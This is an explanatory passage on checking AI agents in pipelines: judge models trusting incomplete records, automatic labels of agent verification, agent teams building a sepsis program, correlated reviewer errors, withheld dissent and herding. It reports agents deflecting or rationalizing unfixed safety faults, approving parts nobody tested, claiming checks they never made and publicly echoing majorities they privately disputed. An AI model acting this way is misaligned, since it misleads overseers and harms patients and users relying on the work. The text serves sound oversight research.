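| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The drop also occurred when the record's only claim was that no replacement was recorded, which was true, and when the researchers removed a different random half of the replacements, which overlapped with the first.

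In 75 of the 77 misses with the incomplete record, the judge raised no objection. A builder couldn't tell from the log alone whether the judge had noticed the conflict and trusted the record or had never noticed it. The researchers later added an option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, so it may have been able to recognize the conflict in many of the cases it had accepted without objection. The other judges used it between zero and three times.

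Warning the judges helped three of them, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 decoys when given the incomplete record. With the warning, it flagged eight, as many as with no record. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing both.

The judges' verdicts added little to the official record where the record was wrong. This doesn't show that the judges were careless, because trusting an official record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps. The test used one collection of documents, in which replacements often repeat the old title and much of the old abstract. The judges may have treated that resemblance as evidence of replacement, which would work less well for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original.

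### Can software recognize a check?

Logs are long, so builders often use software to label what an agent did. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested such labels on eight models that solved math word problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value 15% of the time. The software recorded a check if an agent repeated a calculation from an earlier step, and a claimed check if the agent only wrote a phrase such as "double-check".

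This rule misses corrections that an agent makes without the tool. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, the agent continued with 6 without comment, and the software recorded no check. Agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the calculator errors whose effects the software could trace, depending on the model. These shares are approximate because they come from another automatic rule. Like the judges in the court task, these agents avoided a mistake without leaving an objection to count. A missing tool call therefore rules out a check only if the agent needed the tool to check.

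The rule also counts repetition as checking. One of the researchers reviewed some of the logs and agreed with the software's verification label in 67 of 81 cases, or 83%. That sounds good, but the reviewer found a real check in only six of the 81. Software that never reported a check would have agreed 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

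The agreement expected by chance here was about 76%, which gives a *κ* of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the software had counted a repeated calculation as a check, for example when an agent was stuck in a loop. Only four of the software's 16 "verified" labels matched the reviewer's.

Adeniji and colleagues give three reasons for caution about their agreement figures. The reviewer chose which logs to examine, partly by following the software's flags, so the logs aren't a random sample. The reviewer could also see the automatic labels, and confirmed all of them in one step for 67 of the 90 logs, which makes agreement more likely. A separate detector, which tracked whether calculator errors spread, matched the reviewer in all 19 comparable cases, but only after the researchers had revised it using the same logs.

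Two other people then labeled 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing the automatic labels. One person's agreement with the software's verification label was *κ* = 0.28 and the other's was −0.18. Their agreement with each other was only 0.29. If people can't agree on whether a log shows a check, better software won't solve the problem without a clearer definition of a check.

How often agents check also depends on the task. In the math problems, three models redid between 41% and 70% of the corrupted calculations. In a chemistry task, where the numbers were harder to work out mentally, none of the five models redid any of the 278 corrupted calculations. A builder who finds that agents check easy work can't assume they will also check harder work.

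### When nobody tests the whole system

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents check less when they work in teams. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

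A language model read every agent's log and recorded whether the agent had:

- tested the finished program on real data,
- observed that it was missing many sepsis cases,
- tried to fix the problem,
- deflected it by saying that another agent should fix it, or
- rationalized it by arguing that it didn't need fixing.

An agent ignored the problem if it observed it but took none of the last three actions. Reading another agent's test report didn't count as testing. The labeling model had to quote the log to support each positive label. It also had access to information about how well the finished program had performed, which could have influenced its labels.

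With three of the five models, the team's program caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, but one to five points for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, teams did 3 to 17 points worse.

The next table shows how many percentage points higher each arrangement's sepsis detection rate was than the basic team's, averaged across models. The last column shows the gain that remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, observed the problem and tried to fix it.

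| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain not explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| **Team with a group chat** | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| **Team with a safety lead** | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| **Team with a safety document** | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| **Team with both a lead and a document** | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Using both the safety lead and the safety document was the most reliable arrangement. The group chat's gain could be due to chance.

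Testing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but not the agents' behavior, so this share isn't a causal estimate. In the news task, the share was 16% and could be due to chance. The safety document improved results without making agents test more, so a better outcome doesn't show that the agents checked.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each programmer's part before it counted as finished. In others, the reviewer also had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In either case, the team's log could show an approval for every part even if nobody had run the complete program.

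Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a shared problem to the others, but another experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) told agents in a simulated supply chain either that each was individually responsible for flagging problems or that they shared the responsibility. Arslan expected shared responsibility to reduce warnings more as more companies took part, but found no such effect. The two results are compatible because Arslan changed only the instructions, while a programmer in Srinivasan's teams also had a narrower task than the single agent.

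### What to log for each handoff

A useful log lets someone reconstruct what the agent could have known, what it did and why it reached its verdict.

| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| **The exact input, model version and instructions** | Could the agent have found the fault? |
| **Files and lines returned, tools run and their results** | Did the necessary evidence reach the agent? |
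| **What the agent says it checked, and where** | Does its account match its actions? |
| **Observations, in a separate field from conclusions** | What did it find, apart from what it inferred? |
| **The reason, written before the verdict, and the location of the fault** | Did it reject the work because of the real fault? |
| **The agent's verdict and the pipeline's final status** | Did other software change the result? |
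| **How the run ended** | Did the agent abstain, run out of steps or crash? |
| **Later findings and human corrections** | Was the verdict right? |

Log entries should distinguish what an agent planned from what it did, as *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) does. That paper also separates attempted actions from successful ones, and claimed verification from actual verification. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording what an agent checked and where, separately from its confidence and from whether it was correct. Automatic labels such as "verified" should link to their supporting evidence, and corrections should appear beside the original labels instead of replacing them.

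A fixed list of reasons makes rejections easier to compare. The list should include conflict between sources, which Gemini reported only when given that option. Jin and Chen's categories for false rejections, such as added requirements and complaints about readability, could help people who later review the rejections.

Arslan's supply chain shows why observations need their own field. Each agent filed a report, and those that raised an alarm named the step they suspected. An auditor model then tried to identify the step with the planted defect. In GPT-4.1 mini runs where no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time when it read the reports and 60.3% when it read the original documents. Deleting only the line that named the suspected step raised its accuracy with the reports from 4.1% to 45.2%. But when an agent had named the right step, deleting that line lowered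 the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

By those figures, hiding the agents' suspicions helps if they all miss the right step more than about 26% of the time. The threshold will differ between pipelines. In a second test, on software delivery, hiding the suspicions had no clear downside. If observations and conclusions are in separate fields, a builder can give an auditor the observations first and the conclusions later.

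The invoice gives a 40% discount, but the contract allows only 10%. If the downstream agent accepted the invoice without opening the contract, the log shows a missing check. If the agent opened the contract, saw the 10% limit and still reported that the discount was correct, it had the evidence and misjudged it. If it rejected the invoice over the date format, it stopped the invoice but didn't find the discount error. The builder can also use the saved input to rerun the handoff with a 10% discount and see whether the verdict changes.

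## What does agreement among several agents show?

Suppose a second agent reviews the invoice with the 40% discount and also accepts it. The second review makes the pipeline safer only to the extent that this agent catches faults the first one misses.

Say each agent misses 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second agent misses 30% of the faults that got past the first, so both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If their misses are correlated, the figure is higher. For two agents with the same miss rate *m*, the correlation is

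*ρ* = [P(both miss) − *m*²]/[*m*(1 − *m*)]

The top of the fraction is the excess of joint misses over the independent figure, and the bottom is the largest that excess can be. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both agents miss a fault is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%. Of 100 faults, the first agent misses 30. An independent second agent would catch 21 of those, but one with a correlation of 0.5 would catch only 10.5. A correlation of *ρ* always reduces the number of faults the second agent catches by a fraction *ρ*.

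For larger panels, the share of faults that every agent misses depends on why the misses coincide. Suppose none of the agents can recognize 17.6% of the faults, and each misses 15% of the rest at random. Each agent then misses 30% overall, and the misses of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the share of faults that every agent misses in this case.

| Agents | Independent misses | Shared blind spot | Copies of one verdict |
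|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **2** | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| **3** | 2.7% | 17.9% | 30% |
| **5** | 0.2% | 17.7% | 30% |

Adding reviewers can also make a pipeline reject more sound work. If the pipeline rejects work whenever any agent does, five independent agents that each reject 5% of sound work will together reject 23% of it.

Correlated misses can also make a review look more complete than it is. A builder without an answer key might estimate the total number of faults from the overlap between two agents' catches, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose each agent catches 70 of 100 faults. If their misses are independent, both catch the same 49 faults on average, and the estimated total is 70 × 70/49 = 100. Together they catch 91, so the builder correctly concludes that about nine are left. If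 their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the average overlap rises to 59.5, and the estimated total is only 82. Together they catch 80.5, so the builder concludes that about two faults are left, when there are 19 or 20.

### Why different models miss the same faults

Builders often try to avoid shared mistakes by using a different model for each reviewer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, evaluated more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures were different.

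Agents' misses can be correlated just because some faults are hard for every agent, without any other link between the agents. If agents never miss a fault in the easier half and each independently misses 60% of the harder half, then each agent misses 30% of all faults and two agents both miss 18%, which is a correlation of 0.43.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that shared difficulty could explain most of the overlap between models on 27,842 test items. The typical pair of models had a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.498, but the typical correlation was −0.018 after adjusting for difficulty. A later test of ten models still found a small positive link. Which models failed together was almost unrelated to which company had made them.

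The cause matters for choosing a remedy, though it doesn't change how many faults get through. If the faults are hard for every model, switching providers will help less than giving the reviewers better evidence.

Reviewers of the same handoff also read the same input, which may make them fail together. In Zinner's *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), eight model setups tried to repair corrupted records. When each setup received its own random corruption, the average failure rate was 59.2%, and all eight failed on 4.6% of items. When all eight received the same corruption, the average failure rate was nearly the same, at 59.9%, but all eight failed on 7.0% of items. If the failures had been independent, all eight would have failed on less than 2% of items in both cases. The study didn't meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so the increase is only suggestive.

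### Three ways to reach the same verdict

When three agents accept the same item, the log looks the same whether they were all correct, shared a blind spot, or copied one another. Two observations help distinguish these cases.

| Source of agreement | Verdicts before agents see each other's | Verdicts on a copy with a known fault |
|---|---|---|
| **All judged correctly** | Already agree | Reject |
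| **Shared blind spot** | Already agree | Accept |
| **Copying** | Some differ | Depend on whom the agents copy |

The builder should therefore record each agent's verdict before it sees any other verdict or the upstream agent's conclusion, since agents that see that conclusion may all copy it. If the verdicts differ at first and agree later, the agents influenced one another. That influence may have been good, since an agent can change its verdict because another agent found a real fault. If the verdicts agree from the start, the builder can tell whether the agents are right or make the same mistake only by testing them on work of known quality.

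### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of eight models from different families on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. They compared the models with recorded human judgments across four stages: independent review, the authors' rebuttal, discussion, and the area chair's decision.

Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

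A simple formula shows how eight reviewers can be worth so few. If *k* equally accurate reviewers have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average score is as good as that of

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

reviewers with unrelated errors. For eight reviewers, a correlation of 0.24 gives 3.0 and a correlation of 0.33 gives 2.4. At 0.33, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth only about three. These correlations are illustrations rather than estimates from the study, because human reviewers' errors are also somewhat correlated.

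*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate experiment, nine AI adjudicators made the final decision on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. All nine accepted one paper that the conference had rejected when they read the AI reviews, but most of them rejected it when they read the original human reviews.

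This comparison partly favors the human reviews, because the conference had those same reviews when it made its decision. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. The main count of missed weaknesses leaves out problems that only the models found, and King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, judged AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both results can be true, because one AI review may be excellent even if seven more add little to it.

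Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar "hivemind effect". It also reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could raise the scores AI reviewers gave it, a weakness these reviewers may share.

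*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) found that evaluators disagreed more when they used different models. Seven evaluators ranked policy options from assigned perspectives, such as safety or efficiency. When each used a different small model, a measure of how much their first choices clustered fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. But these questions have no right answer, and one model often drifted from its assigned perspective, so some of the extra disagreement was probably error.

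### Disagreement that never reaches the log

An agent can disagree with its colleagues and still record no rejection. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, modeled teams in which each agent has a private answer and a public one, and teammates see only the public one. Three rates determine whether a correct minority can win over the team:

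- The **withholding rate**, *c*, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority publicly states the majority's answer.
- The **internalization rate**, *a*, is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- The **net correction rate**, *γ*, is how much more often agents facing dissent change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Suppose almost everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, a share *ca* of the correct agents state the majority's answer and come to hold it. The share 1 − *c* who speak up win others over at the net rate *γ*. The number of correct agents is therefore multiplied in each round by

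1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

This is greater than one only when *c* is below the critical rate

*c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the critical rate is 0.55. A correct minority then grows by 16% per round if agents withhold 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% per round if they withhold 70%.

An ordinary log doesn't contain private answers, so in each round the researchers added a second query that gave the agent the same information and asked for its own answer, which nobody else would see. An agent had an opportunity to dissent whenever its previous private answer differed from the majority of the public answers it could see. If it then gave the majority's answer publicly, the researchers counted that as withholding. If its new private answer also matched the majority's, they counted it as internalization too. They then used these counts in a Bayesian model that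 allowed for differences between tasks to estimate a range of plausible values for each rate, and from those, a range for the gap between *c* and *c*\*.

In the main test, teams of five agents chose between two job candidates. A shared briefing listed three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger, while the agents' private notes contained enough findings to reverse the choice. Across nine models and three instructions, discussion helped less as the withholding rate rose relative to the critical rate. Agents withheld more when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks.

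The researchers also controlled the public answers directly. When software replaced every public answer with the majority's, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. When it published the private answers instead, only GPT-4o mini improved. The other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private, so publishing the private answers changed little.

The withholding rate also counts agents that had changed their minds, sometimes for good reason. For models that reason before answering, most cases counted as withholding were ones where both the shared evidence and the agent's new private answer favored the majority. These models mostly adopted the majority's view and rarely concealed their own. They also tended to share evidence that supported their own choice. Switching reasoning off generally made them adopt the majority's view less often and gain more from discussion.

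Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test with groups of four. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

A builder can use the same method on a panel of reviewers by asking each one for a private verdict as well as a public one. The private verdict is still only the model's response to a different prompt, but a private "reject" with a public "accept" reveals a disagreement that the rejection rate leaves out.

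### When reviewers can see the count

A long run of acceptances may contain very little information if reviewers can see how earlier ones voted. Suppose agents review a faulty item one after another. Each would miss the fault 30% of the time alone, but copies the leading verdict once it is ahead by two. The first two agents both accept with a probability of 9% and both reject with a probability of 49%. Otherwise the votes are level and the process starts again. Acceptance therefore takes the lead with a probability of

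0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%

and every later agent accepts too. If 100 agents had voted independently, a majority for acceptance would have been almost impossible.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) looked for this behavior in 168,480 agents built on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group worked without seeing earlier choices. Eight groups saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and eight more saw the songs sorted by that number.

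In every model, visible counts moved the recommendations away from those of the independent group. When agents saw only the counts, this divergence was on average about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people, and when the songs were also sorted, it was four times as large. In all 13 models, when the lists were sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the independent group did. The human groups moved back toward independent preferences over time in 15 of 16 cases, while the agent groups with sorted lists barely moved on average.

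More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded the ones they liked. Following the crowd is also less clearly a mistake in matters of taste, so these results don't show how many faults a panel of reviewers would miss. Still, hiding the running count until each agent has recorded its verdict is a simple precaution.

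### Using the way a consensus formed

A unanimous final vote can come from knowledge or a shared mistake, but the votes leading up to it may help distinguish the two. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, used this history to decide when a medical question-answering system should abstain. The system samples eight answers from one model. If they differ, it retrieves medical documents, shows the model the earlier answers and samples again. It stops when all eight answers agree or after eight rounds.

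On the MedQA benchmark, the first vote was unanimous for 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder expert-level benchmark, 79% of the unanimous first votes were wrong. Late agreement was less reliable than early agreement. When voting on MedQA ended in round four, 58.2% of the answers were wrong.

Agreement in the final vote barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.51). A score based on the history of the votes, the explanations and the document searches reached 0.70, but agreement in the first round alone reached 0.68. Most of the useful information was therefore available before the model saw any earlier answers.

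When the first vote is unanimous, there is no history of disagreement to examine. The researchers therefore checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, then challenged the answer by retrieving documents that might contradict it and asking the model again. The challenge overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones across three benchmarks. The content of the documents mattered, since irrelevant ones overturned only 1.0% of the wrong answers on MedQA.

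However, the challenge left most wrong answers unchanged. On MedQA, a challenge with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of right ones. Abstaining only when the challenge overturned an answer would reduce the error rate from 13.4% to 12.4%. Combining the check on explanations with a count of how many of the eight samples kept their answer worked better. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%.

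The researchers used calibration questions to set the threshold for answering, testing whether the error rate among answered questions was below a chosen limit of 15%. Unlike the conformal rule described earlier, this method gives a guarantee about the cases in which the system acts, but it also requires new questions to resemble the calibration set. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions, with models of about eight billion parameters.

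### Forty-five agents reviewing each other's findings

Anthropic's experiment with software vulnerabilities shows how hard it can be to interpret agreement. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents sharing the forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million.

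About half of the team's findings came from code that the separate agents had no instructions to search. The team and the separate agents found a similar number of vulnerabilities per token in the code that both searched. The team found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found. Even a team of 45 agents can agree that it has nothing more to report while serious vulnerabilities remain.

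The 266 findings show how productive the team's search was, but not how well the agents reviewed one another's work. Anthropic warns that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of a software project "mvp-game-loop". If the reviewers and the arbiter use the same model, a false finding could pass both checks because both miss the same kind of error.

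A builder could test this by planting invalid vulnerability reports among the real ones and having each reviewer record a verdict before reading the forum. Running the supposed exploit on a test copy of the software would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' opinions.
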